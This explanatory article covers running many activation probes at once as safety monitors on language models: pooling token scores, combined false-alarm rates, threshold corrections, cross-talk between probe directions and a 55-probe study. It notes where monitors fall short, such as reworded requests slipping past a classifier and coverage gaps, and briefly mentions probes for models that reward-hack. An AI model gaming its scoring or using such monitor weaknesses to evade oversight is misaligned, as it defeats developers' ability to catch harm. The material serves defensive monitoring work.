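# Running many activation probes at once: overlapping errors, combined false alarms and gaps in coverage

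## What activation probes are and why several are run at once

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a language model and scores one property of the text, such as whether the user wants help with a weapon or a fraud. Developers use probes as monitors that need little compute. A high score can stop a reply or send the conversation to a slower, more careful reviewer. Each probe covers one property, so developers who worry about several harms now run several probes on the same model at once. The probes share their input, and their mistakes combine in ways that can't be seen from the accuracy of any single probe.

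### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each list has 8,192 numbers. The layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so the word "charge" gets different activations in a question about batteries than in one about explosives. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information about the model's computations but opaque to human readers.

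A linear probe, the simplest kind, turns one token's activations into one number:

s = w·h + b

Here h is the activation vector, w is a vector of the same length that holds the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and sums the results. Geometrically, w is a direction, and s measures how far h lies along it. The probe raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold that the developer chooses. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a more elaborate probe with about 350,000 parameters and a memory that carries over from token to token.

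Training a probe requires labelled texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) run each text through the model and save the activations at one layer near the middle. They then adjust the probe's weights, keeping the language model fixed, to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that pushes the probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) towards 1 on harmful texts and towards 0 on harmless ones. The texts can also be synthetic. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the training set.

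A training label usually covers a whole exchange, while the probe scores every token in it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives each token the label of its whole completion, which can penalise a probe for correctly scoring harmless tokens as harmless. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, that paragraph is labelled harmless in one and harmful in the other, and training pushes the probe's score there towards 50%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by weighting the loss towards the highest-scoring tokens, so that a harmless opening contributes little to the loss.

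Alfano and colleagues instead label short chunks of each conversation. In one matched comparison, this raised the probe's score for picking out harmful requests from 0.641 to 0.900, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labelling whole conversations still worked slightly better (0.958 against 0.947) for finding which conversations contained any harm.

### From token scores to one verdict

A conversation of a thousand tokens produces a thousand scores, which the developer has to pool into one. Suppose, in two invented conversations of that length, ordinary tokens score −2 and a pooled score above 0 triggers an alarm. The first conversation is harmless but has one stray token that scores +4. The second has a harmful passage of 20 tokens, each scoring +4.

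| Pooling rule | One stray token | Harmful passage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.99 | −1.88 |
| Maximum | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Highest mean of 10 consecutive tokens | −1.4 | +4.0 |
| Highest moving average (α = 0.1) | −1.4 | +3.3 |

The mean misses the harmful passage. The maximum catches it but also raises a false alarm on the stray token. Averaging over a short stretch of tokens catches the passage without raising the false alarm.

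At each token, the moving average in the last row becomes α times the current score plus (1 − α) times the old average, which starts at −2 here. It needs only one stored number per conversation, so Cunningham and colleagues use it in live operation, although they train with a mean over 16 tokens. With α = 0.5, the value Kramár and colleagues used for this kind of probe, the stray token alone would lift the average to +1 and set off the alarm.

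No pooling rule works best on all real data. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) used probes on a model's reasoning to predict harmful answers. The maximum did about as well as the mean, while the last token's score did far worse. McKenzie and colleagues also got poor results from the last token, but they found that averages beat the maximum, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation. Kramár and colleagues were looking for small harmful parts of very long prompts, where averaging dilutes the signal, so they moved towards using maxima. A developer with probes for several harms may therefore need several pooling rules.

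### Measuring a probe's errors

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one.

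The table uses an invented probe to show how these measures can diverge. It groups 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations into four bands by score. The last two columns give the rates that result when the developer sets the threshold at the bottom of each band.

| Score band | Harmful | Harmless | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 40 | 10 | 40% | 1% |
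| High | 45 | 90 | 85% | 10% |
| Middle | 10 | 200 | 95% | 30% |
| Lowest | 5 | 700 | 100% | 100% |

There are 100,000 ways to pair a harmful conversation with a harmless one. The harmful conversation scores higher in 92,075 of these pairs, counting each pair in the same band as half, so the AUROC is 0.92. Yet at a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe misses 60 harmful conversations in 100. The AUROC can be high despite these misses because the part of the curve below a 1% false-positive rate is only 0.01 wide, so it can add at most 0.01 to the AUROC.

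A monitor has to work in that strip if its alarms interrupt users. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, the strict threshold in the table gives 400 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones per million conversations.

Real probes can also have a high AUROC but miss many cases at a low false-positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91, but their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones about computer security, and its AUROC was 0.962. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless conversations, it caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. A text classifier based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had nearly the same AUROC, 0.953, but caught only 52.7% of the harmful requests and flagged just 0.13% of the harmless ones. Detectors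 with similar AUROCs can therefore behave quite differently at the thresholds in use.

A threshold that gives the right false-positive rate on one set of harmless texts may give a different rate on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that thresholds did not carry over between datasets, and that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent set. Small samples make this worse. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a threshold set on 100 harmless cases to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% on the test data. Rewording can also cause a classifier to miss requests it would otherwise flag. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a text classifier that ranked requests almost as well after persuasive framing was added, with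 AUROC falling by at most 0.03, but flagged only 11% of the requests it had flagged in plain wording.

### Why developers want several probes

The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own small calculation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a linear probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Running a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, on the same token takes about 8 billion. On those figures, about 20,000 probes would take as much computation as one small text classifier.

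Probes slow down a live model more than you would expect from operation counts, because activations have to be copied and replies may have to wait for a score. With 64 simultaneous users, Alfano and colleagues measured a 4.8% loss of output when their probe shared a processor with the model, and 0.6% when it had its own extra processor. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, a software library for running probes on live models, states that the delays of all probes that can halt a reply add up. Probes that only observe can run in the background and add no delay.

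A tenth probe therefore takes little compute to run, but building it takes substantial work. Alfano and colleagues write that an extension from cyber misuse to biological weapons would require its own training data, policy and evaluations. The distinction between harmful and harmless activity also differs by field. Scanning a network is normal work for a security tester and becomes misuse only with a malicious purpose, and examples that teach a probe this distinction are of little use for detecting fraud.

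Separate scores also make it possible to respond differently to different harms. Khatri's library lets each probe return its own instruction to continue, flag or abort. If a probe is too slow, a safety check can end the reply, while a quality check can let it continue. Some probes detect traits unrelated to the user's intentions. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is scored, and the model's developers are the ones who need to handle those alarms. AI companies already rely on probes, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring.

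Developers can cover many harms with three main designs. With independent probes, they train each probe on its own data and give it its own threshold, so they can replace the fraud probe without changing the weapons probe. A multi-label monitor is one classifier trained jointly on all the traits. It scores each trait separately and can report several at once, which suits a request that is both fraudulent and threatening. A general harm probe gives a single score for anything dangerous, so developers don't have to list every harm beforehand, but its alarm does not identify the harm. The "high-stakes" probe of McKenzie and colleagues comes close to this third design.

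Training a multi-label monitor gives the same result as training independent probes on the same examples if the monitor is purely linear and its training loss is the sum of one loss per trait. This is because the weights for a trait such as fraud appear only in that trait's loss. The results differ when the traits share a hidden layer, or when the joint training set has a label for every trait on every example and the separate sets do not.

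### What interference between probes means

A probe reads activations without changing them, so adding a ninth probe to a set of eight does not affect the original eight scores. "Interference" here means overlap in the probes' scores and errors.

Probes' errors can overlap because the probes read the same activations. Suppose fraud in a text shifts the activation vector by d. The score of a weapons probe with weights w then changes by w·d. This change is zero if w and d are perpendicular. Otherwise, fraud changes the weapons score even when the text has nothing to do with weapons. This effect is called cross-talk, and it would occur even if no fraud probe were running. Two probes can also err on the same texts because of flaws their training sets share, such as a lack of harmless examples with alarming vocabulary.

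Probes do not affect each other unless an alarm triggers steering, in which the system adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards a safer reply. Alfano and colleagues propose using their probe this way, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) steers with the probe's own weight vector. If the system adds c·v to an activation, the score of another probe that reads it afterwards changes by c(w·v), where w is that probe's weight vector. The model then carries the change into deeper layers and later tokens, where no such simple formula applies. A developer who uses steering therefore has to test the probes together with steering switched on.

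Stopping a reply has a milder effect. The other probes never run on the text the model would have written, so records from live use can understate how often two probes would have raised an alarm on the same conversation.

Overlap between probes' errors is good for false alarms but bad for missed harms. Ten probes that each flag 1% of harmless conversations flag the fewest in total when they all flag the same ones. A second probe reduces missed harms only if it catches some that the first one missed. *Activation Monitoring* reports that the errors of probes and text classifiers are uncorrelated, but text classifiers do not take activations as input. Two probes on the same layer take the same activations as input, so their errors may well be more correlated.

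A developer who runs several probes at once needs to know how many harmless conversations the whole set flags, and how much of that total comes from overlap. The developer also needs to know whether probes for different harms use different directions, whether the angle between those directions predicts shared mistakes, and whether joint training reduces those mistakes at an equal false-positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues warn of blind spots when developers must choose in advance which concepts to monitor. Some harms will have no probe, and it is an open question whether probes for similar harms, or a general probe, would catch them.

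## What probability theory says about combined false alarms

The simplest way to combine several probes is the OR rule, under which the system raises an alarm if any probe does. Adding a probe under this rule never reduces the share of harmless conversations that the system flags. How fast that share grows depends on how often the probes err on the same conversations.

### The OR-rule formula and its limits

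Suppose that each of K probes flags a share a of harmless conversations and that their errors are independent. A single probe raises no alarm on a harmless conversation with probability 1 − a, and all K raise none with probability (1 − a)^K. The overall false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless conversations that at least one probe flags, is therefore

1 − (1 − a)^K

If ten probes each flag 1% of harmless conversations and their errors are independent, together they flag about 9.6%. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes 55 linear probes, each for a different kind of harmful question. If 55 such probes ran as monitors at 1% each, with independent errors, together they would flag about 42% of harmless conversations.

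If the probes' errors aren't independent, the formula no longer applies, but the overall rate still has a lower and an upper limit. It is at least as high as the largest single rate, because all of that probe's false alarms count. It is at most the sum of the rates, because the sum counts every flagged conversation at least once. Ten probes at 1% each give an overall rate between 1%, when they all flag the same conversations, and 10%, when no two flag the same one. If their errors were independent, the rate would be about 9.6%, close to the upper limit.

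The average number of false alarms does not depend on how much the probes overlap. Ten probes with a 1% false alarm rate each raise an average of 10 alarms per 100 harmless conversations, whether those alarms fall on a few conversations or many. The overall false alarm rate therefore equals the sum of the individual rates divided by the average number of alarms per flagged harmless conversation. If flagged harmless conversations set off an average of four probes, the overall rate is 10% / 4 = 2.5%.

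### How correlation changes the total

For two probes with false-positive rates a and b, the share of harmless conversations that both flag is

ab + r·√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here r is the correlation between the two probes' false alarms, each coded as 1 for an alarm and 0 for none. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The overall rate is a + b minus this joint rate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula for the rate at which two models both accept a false claim.

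If two probes each flag 1% of harmless conversations and their false alarms have a correlation of r = 0.3, both probes flag 0.307% of harmless conversations, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. At least one probe flags 2% − 0.307%, or about 1.69%, compared with 1.99% under independence. When false alarm rates are this low, r is close to the share of one probe's false alarms that the other probe also raises, which is 31% here.

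Two probes' false alarm rates limit how correlated their false alarms can be. If both rates are 1%, the correlation can't be below about −0.01, because even independent probes would share so few false alarms that there is almost no overlap to remove. This is why independence is so close to the worst case for combined false alarms. Unequal rates also limit positive correlation. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of error rates of 10% and 5%, where both err together 0.5% of the time if they are independent and at most 5% of the time otherwise. Even at that maximum, the correlation is only 0.69.

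Two probes' alarms can be much less correlated than their scores. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.3, alarms at a 1% threshold have a correlation of about 0.05. An alarm correlation of 0.3 requires a score correlation of about 0.75. Two probes can therefore have fairly correlated scores on ordinary traffic and still raise mostly separate false alarms.

With more than two probes, pairwise correlations don't determine the combined false alarm rate. For example, ten probes could each have a 1% false alarm rate, with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair. If each flagged harmless conversation sets off three or four probes, the combined rate is 2.7%. If 0.3% of harmless conversations set off all ten probes and every other false alarm comes from a single probe, the combined rate is 7.2%. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, so the developer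 has to run all the probes on harmless conversations and count how many are flagged by at least one.

### What overlap does to recall

When two detectors look for the same harm, there is no reason to have the second if it catches only harmful conversations that the first already catches. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 patients took twice. The table gives results for one test and for two tests under the OR rule. The middle rows are calculated from the first test's accuracy, and the last row shows the observed results.

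| | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 90.0% | 9.9% |
| Two tests, independent errors | 99.0% | 18.9% |
| Two tests, correlation 0.5 | 94.5% | 14.4% |
| Two tests, as measured | 90.0% | 13.6% |

The repeat test raised 48 new false alarms and found no new cancers, because it missed the same patient as the first test. Only ten patients had cancer, so the measured recall is a rough figure. Still, if the two tests had missed patients independently, the repeat would have found, on average, nine more of every hundred cancers.

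Fanshawe and colleagues estimated the correlation separately for sick and healthy patients, at 0.67 and 0.48 respectively. A developer with two probes for the same harm would want the reverse pattern, with shared errors on harmless conversations and different errors on harmful ones. Shared errors on harmful conversations matter less when the probes cover different harms, because nobody relies on the fraud probe to catch what the weapons probe misses.

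### Repeated checks within a conversation

A probe may score a conversation at every token or after every turn, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* applies the formula to a detector that flags 5% of harmless cases per check. If the checks are independent, the detector flags 40.1% of harmless tasks at least once in ten checks and 64.2% in 20. Ten probes that each have a 1% false alarm rate per check and run after each of 20 turns have 200 chances to raise a false alarm, which would give an overall rate of 87% if all the checks were independent.

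Successive checks are not independent, because later activations draw on the same earlier text. The combined false-alarm rate is therefore probably lower than it would be for independent checks, but the rate per check isn't enough to calculate how much lower. Suppose two probes each flag 1% of turns. If the first probe's false alarms fall in a few conversations and the second's are scattered, the second disturbs many more users. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* therefore recommends that developers first decide which unit a false alarm disrupts, such as a request or a whole task with its retries, then take the highest score within each harmless unit and set the threshold using those maxima.

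False alarms also accumulate in medical screening, over years instead of turns. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* models a test that wrongly flags 2% of healthy people each time. About 18% of those who take it every two years from age 50 get at least one false alarm by 74. Yearly testing raises this to about 30%.

### A measured case: the PLCO cancer screening trial

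Large studies that follow the same people through several different detectors are rare. One comes from the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal, and Ovarian (PLCO) Cancer Screening Trial in the United States. *Cumulative Incidence of False-Positive Results in Repeated, Multimodal Cancer Screening* (Croswell, Kramer and colleagues, 2009) analysed 68,436 participants aged 55 to 74, who could take up to 14 tests over three years. Both sexes had chest X-rays and sigmoidoscopies, which examine the lower bowel with a camera. Men also had a blood test and a physical examination for prostate cancer, and women had a blood test and an ultrasound scan for ovarian cancer. A positive result counted as false if doctors did not diagnose the cancer being tested for within three years.

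After 14 tests, the estimated chance of at least one false positive was 60.4% for men and 48.8% for women. The chance of having an invasive procedure because of a false positive was 28.5% for men and 22.1% for women.

The supplementary tables from Croswell and colleagues give the false-positive risk for each kind of test, so we can check the OR-rule formula against the measured totals. The first and last columns of the table below give the limits that hold however the errors overlap.

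| | Largest single risk | Measured total | Total if independent | Sum of risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, first 4 tests | 24.3% | 36.7% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Women, first 4 tests | 16.1% | 26.2% | 27.2% | 29.9% |
| Men, all 14 tests | 41.8% | 60.4% | 67.5% | 94.6% |
| Women, all 14 tests | 29.2% | 48.8% | 53.2% | 67.0% |

The measured totals are all a little below those calculated by assuming independence, as expected if some healthy people are prone to false alarms on several tests. The comparison is approximate because not everyone took every test and the analysis had to estimate the missing results. The actual results also show overlap, with 49,880 false positives spread among 29,517 people, an average of 1.7 each.

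The same arithmetic applies to probes, but their total may not be as close to the figure for independent tests as the trial's was. An X-ray and a blood test examine different things, while probes on one layer read the same activations. The probes' false alarms could overlap much more, which would put the total further below the independent figure. The trial doesn't show how much further. Croswell and colleagues recommend that writers of screening guidelines weigh the risks and benefits of whole screening programmes instead of single tests, and this recommendation applies to probes too.

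One inaccurate detector can dominate the combined false alarm rate. *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result* (White and Algeri, 2023) applies the formula for independent tests to the tests that US guidelines recommend for eleven diseases. It estimates a lifetime risk of at least one false positive of 85.5% for women and 38.9% for men in the baseline groups. For men who also choose regular prostate tests, which wrongly flag about 10% of healthy men each time, the risk rises to 74.2%.

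### When harm is rare

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the system catches 90% of those. In a million conversations, 100 are harmful and the system flags 90 of them. At an overall false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 110 is real. At 9.6%, the rate for ten independent probes, it flags about 95,600 harmless ones, and about one alarm in 1,060 is real.

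That second figure assumes that the nine extra probes catch no additional harmful conversations. If each of the ten probes covers its own harm, and each harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the system catches 900 harmful conversations per million. About one alarm in 107 is then real, almost the same as with a single probe. The share of real alarms falls when the added probes target much rarer harms than those already covered, at the same false-positive rate. Such a probe may still be worth running if the harm is severe enough, but it needs a stricter threshold.

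The share of alarms that are real can also change while the detector stays the same. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports on one test that screens for many cancers. In the first round, 58.0% of positive results were real, compared with 50.4% in the second and 45.8% in the third, probably because earlier rounds had already found many of the detectable cancers. Of the 303 people with false positives in the first round, 54 had a cancer diagnosis during the next two rounds, so some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct detections of cancers not yet diagnosed.

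### Stricter thresholds and their price

A developer can limit the combined false alarm rate by allowing each probe a lower rate. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable total by the number of probes, so a 1% total over ten probes allows 0.1% each. This keeps the total within 1% however the false alarms overlap, because the combined rate never exceeds the sum of the individual rates. The Šidák correction calculates each probe's rate from the formula for independent false alarms, which gives 1 − (1 − 0.01)^(1/10), or 0.1005%. This is a negligible gain over Bonferroni, and the guarantee is weaker, because the total could slightly exceed 1% if the false alarms overlap less than independent ones would.

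Both corrections reduce recall. The table shows estimates of the loss, assuming that a probe's scores on harmless and harmful conversations follow two normal curves of equal width. It covers a strong probe that catches 90% of harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate and a weaker one that catches 43% at that rate, the figure McKenzie and colleagues reported for their best probe.

| Probes sharing a 1% total | Allowance per probe | Recall, strong probe | Recall, weaker probe |
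|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 43% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 70% | 17% |
| 55 | 0.018% | 52% | 8% |

Real scores won't follow normal curves exactly, especially in the extreme tail, so these figures are only rough estimates of the loss. If they are about right, a strong probe can share its false-alarm allowance with nine others and stay useful, while a weaker one loses more than half of its detections.

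The allowances need not be equal. A developer who cares most about weapons could give the weapons probe 0.5% and split the other 0.5% equally among the remaining nine. With ten strong probes on the same normal curves, recall for weapons rises from 70% to 85%, and recall for each other harm falls to 64%. *Optimal Weighted Tests for Replication Studies and the ‘Two‐Trials Rule’* notes that weighted Bonferroni rules like this one control the combined false-alarm rate even when the tests are correlated. The weights should reflect the severity of each harm and how much recall its probe gains from a looser threshold.

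Statisticians have refined these corrections for clinical trials with several outcomes, but not all of the refinements help here. In *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons*, Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler (2019) compared several, including the Holm method, which tests the most extreme result at the Bonferroni level and loosens the level for the next result only if the first passes. Holm therefore has the same chance as Bonferroni of raising at least one false alarm, and of raising at least one correct alarm. For a set of probes, it could help name a second harm in a conversation already flagged, but it wouldn't flag any more conversations.

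Another method in that comparison, Dubey/Armitage-Parmar, replaces the number of tests K with K^(1 − r), where r is the average correlation between outcomes. Ten probes whose scores correlate at 0.3 would count as about five, so each would get a false-alarm allowance of about 0.2%. Vickerstaff and colleagues call the method ad hoc, and it can fail badly for probes. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, their extreme values overlap so little that the combined false-alarm rate would be about 1.8% instead of the intended 1%.

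### Setting the thresholds jointly

A developer can avoid guessing the overlap by measuring it on harmless conversations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix a common scale for all probes, for instance by subtracting each probe's average score on harmless text and dividing by its spread.
2. Run every probe on a fresh sample of harmless conversations.
3. Keep only the highest scaled score in each conversation, across all probes and all checks.
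4. Choose a threshold that 1% of these maxima exceed.

If the probes tend to flag the same conversations, the threshold comes out lower than under Bonferroni and the developer regains some recall; otherwise there is little to regain. *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals* tested similar methods, which estimate the overlap by reshuffling the data, in simulated clinical trials where the target for the chance of at least one false finding was 5%. Without correction, that chance fell as correlation rose but was still about 8% at a correlation of 0.8. Bonferroni kept it to the target at correlations up to 0.6 and was stricter than necessary above that. The Romano-Wolf method, which takes the correlation into account, kept it to the target throughout.

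To be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most α, a developer calibrating probes jointly needs at least log(0.05)/log(1 − α) independent harmless cases, according to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. That is 59 cases for a 5% rate and 299 for 1%. With only the minimum number of cases, the threshold has to be the highest score in the sample, which is usually much stricter than necessary and lowers recall. One of the paper's four tests had only 23 independent harmless task templates for calibration, too few to certify any threshold even for a 10% rate, which requires 29.

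Calibrating the set as a whole still takes less data than calibrating the probes one by one. Certifying a 0.1% rate for a single probe takes 2,995 harmless cases, ten times as many as certifying 1% for the whole set. But if the developer later replaces one probe, the joint threshold has no guarantee until someone repeats the measurement.

The guarantee also holds only on average, and only for conversations like those in the sample. One text-based monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* raised two false alarms on 75 harmless cases, a rate of 2.7%. Both were in tasks that used the workplace chat program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. Two false alarms are too few to estimate a rate for Slack tasks, but false alarms from a set of probes could easily be concentrated in the same way. With an overall rate of 1%, most users might see almost no false alarms while security testers see them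 constantly.

### Rules that require agreement

Under the AND rule, the system raises an alarm only if both detectors do, so its false-positive rate is the joint rate from the correlation formula. For two detectors at 1% each, that is 0.01% if their errors are independent and 0.31% at r = 0.3. Overlap on harmless conversations therefore raises the false-positive rate here, whereas it lowers it under the OR rule. The AND rule also reduces recall, but *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a lower bound, the sum of the two recalls minus 1. If two detectors each catch 90% of a harm, the AND rule still catches at least 80%.

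*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) combined a monitor based on a model's internal features with a hand-written sentence parser on a simple grammatical task. The feature monitor raised some false alarms and the parser raised none, so the AND rule, which requires both to agree, removed them all while recall stayed at 100%. The OR rule did no better than the feature monitor alone. This was an easy case because a few lines of code can solve the task perfectly, and no comparable parser exists for fraud or weapons.

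A k-of-n rule flags a conversation when at least k of n detectors raise an alarm. With three probes for the same harm and a two-of-three rule, each probe could flag 5.9% of harmless conversations and the rule would still flag only 1%, if the probes' errors are independent. The looser thresholds would catch many more harmful cases. But if all three probes err on the same conversations, the rule would flag 5.9% of harmless conversations, almost six times what the developer planned for.

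None of these agreement rules suits probes for different harms. A request for help with fraud should trigger only the fraud probe, so a rule that requires a second alarm will miss it.

### Combining the scores themselves

Logical rules reduce each score to a yes or no, so they discard the difference between a score just below the threshold and one far below it. The Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the best possible rule for a given false-positive rate. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, the rule with the highest recall raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio is large enough:

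p(scores | harmful) / p(scores | harmless)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely this combination of scores is for a harmful conversation than for a harmless one. Suppose we use two of the weaker probes from the earlier table to detect the same harm. If their scores follow normal curves and are independent within each class, the likelihood ratio depends only on the sum of the two scores. The table compares the rules at the same overall false-positive rate of 1%.

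| Rule | Each probe's own false-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One probe alone | 1% | 43% |
| OR | 0.5% | 56% |
| AND | 10% | 65% |
| Likelihood ratio | no separate thresholds | 76% |

These gains depend on the two probes carrying different information. If their scores correlate at 0.5 among both harmful and harmless conversations, the likelihood-ratio rule catches 56% instead of 76%. If the two scores are always identical, it catches 43%, the same as one probe alone.

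When probes cover different harms, the numerator becomes a weighted sum with one term per harm. Each weight can combine the harm's frequency and severity. One very high score can then trigger an alarm on its own, as under the OR rule, and several moderately high scores can trigger one together. The largest term also indicates which harm is most likely.

The lemma assumes that the developer knows both probabilities exactly. In practice they have to be estimated from examples, which gets harder with each added probe. *Likelihood-ratio ranking of gravitational-wave candidates in a non-Gaussian background* (2012) applies the method to combine several measurements of each candidate signal into a single ranking. A developer with less data can fit a logistic regression to the probes' scores, which is one of the methods Fanshawe and colleagues list for combining tests. An estimated ratio is not guaranteed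 to be the best rule, and it can rank an unfamiliar harm low if no similar combination of scores appeared among the harmful examples.

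## Measurements of how far probe directions overlap

Few researchers have counted how often probes flag the same harmless conversations. It is more common to compare the probes' weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The comparison takes little compute because it needs no conversations. It can mislead because it leaves out the activations, which also affect whether two probes' scores rise and fall together.

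### From angles to correlated scores

The covariance matrix of the activations, Σ, has one entry for every pair of coordinates. The entry is positive if the two coordinates tend to be high on the same texts. The correlation between the scores of two linear probes is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The numerator is the covariance of the two scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

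Suppose activations have only two coordinates, each with variance 1, and the covariance between them is 0.6. A probe with weights w₁ = (1, 0) reads only the first coordinate, and one with w₂ = (0, 1) reads only the second. The probes are perpendicular, but the formula gives their scores a correlation of 0.6/√(1 · 1) = 0.6. If w₂ is instead (−0.6, 1), the two weight vectors are about 121° apart, but the scores are uncorrelated. Cosine and correlation are guaranteed to agree only if the activations vary equally in every direction, which they don't in real models.

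For false alarms, the covariance Σ has to come from harmless conversations alone. In a mixture of harmful and harmless conversations, two good probes correlate simply because both score the harmful ones higher. If two scores are uncorrelated within each group but both average three within-group standard deviations higher on harmful conversations, their correlation in an even mixture is 0.69.

The formula applies to scores at a single token or to averages over tokens, but not to the maximum over tokens. Alarms are again much less correlated than scores. If the scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.6, alarms at a 1% threshold have a correlation of about 0.18.

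### Cross-talk

Cross-talk is the effect of one trait on another trait's probe. Suppose a weapons probe has weights (0.8, 0.6), and fraud of strength 2 shifts the activations by (0, 2). The weapons score rises by 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, even though the conversation never mentions weapons. If the score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold flags 1% of ordinary conversations, the weapons probe flags about 13% of conversations with this much fraud.

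Those alarms are correct under the OR rule because the conversations are harmful, but they have the wrong harm label and may go to the wrong reviewer. Cross-talk raises the false-positive rate when harmless text causes the same shift. A bank's training material on fraud might do this.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls feature directions entangled if they are not perpendicular and notes that some entanglement may be inherent. For example, toxic text usually expresses negative sentiment, so a toxicity probe that ignored sentiment would discard useful evidence.

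### Why probes for different harms may share a signal

One simple way to build a probe is to subtract the average activation on harmless texts from the average on harmful texts. Suppose that for each harm this difference is the sum of a part g, shared by all harms, and a perpendicular part r, specific to that harm. If the specific parts are also perpendicular to each other and as long as g, the cosine between any two probes is 0.5. If g is twice as long as the specific parts, the cosine is 0.8.

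The shared part could be a general representation of harm inside the model, or anything else that distinguishes the harmful texts from the harmless ones. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that the harmful requests in AdvBench all end with a full stop, while the ordinary instructions in Alpaca, another widely used dataset, mostly don't. A classifier that used only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. Harm probes trained on these two datasets could share a "full stop" direction unless the researcher removes the punctuation first, as Llorente-Saguer did.

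Using the same harmless texts for every probe increases the overlap, because each direction is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless texts, so chance features of the harmless texts affect every direction. If the harmful and harmless texts did not really differ, and each average came from ten texts, any two directions would still have a cosine of about 0.5, because half the random variation in each would come from the same harmless average.

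### The 55-probe study

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained the 55 harm probes mentioned in the last section, in a paper also titled *Death by a Thousand Directions*. Each probe covers one subcategory of CatQA, a set of harmful questions on subjects ranging from racial hate and weapons to employment scams and tax planning. For each subcategory, the researchers ran 10 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 10 Alpaca instructions as the harmless comparison. They trained the probes on the output of the attention component at each layer.

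The probes reached an average test accuracy of 0.90 and an average AUROC of about 0.97. Each probe had 20 prompts, and the test set was a tenth of the data, so accuracy was measured either on two prompts per probe or on tokens from prompts that also appeared in training.

Shah and colleagues then applied singular value decomposition to the 55 weight vectors to find the directions that account for most of their total squared length, or energy. The effective rank is the number of perpendicular directions needed to reach a given share of that energy. At a 95% share, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. If the weight vectors are about equally long, a typical probe therefore lies within about 13° of a single line. Results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct were similar, but its effective rank fell to 1 only at lower shares.

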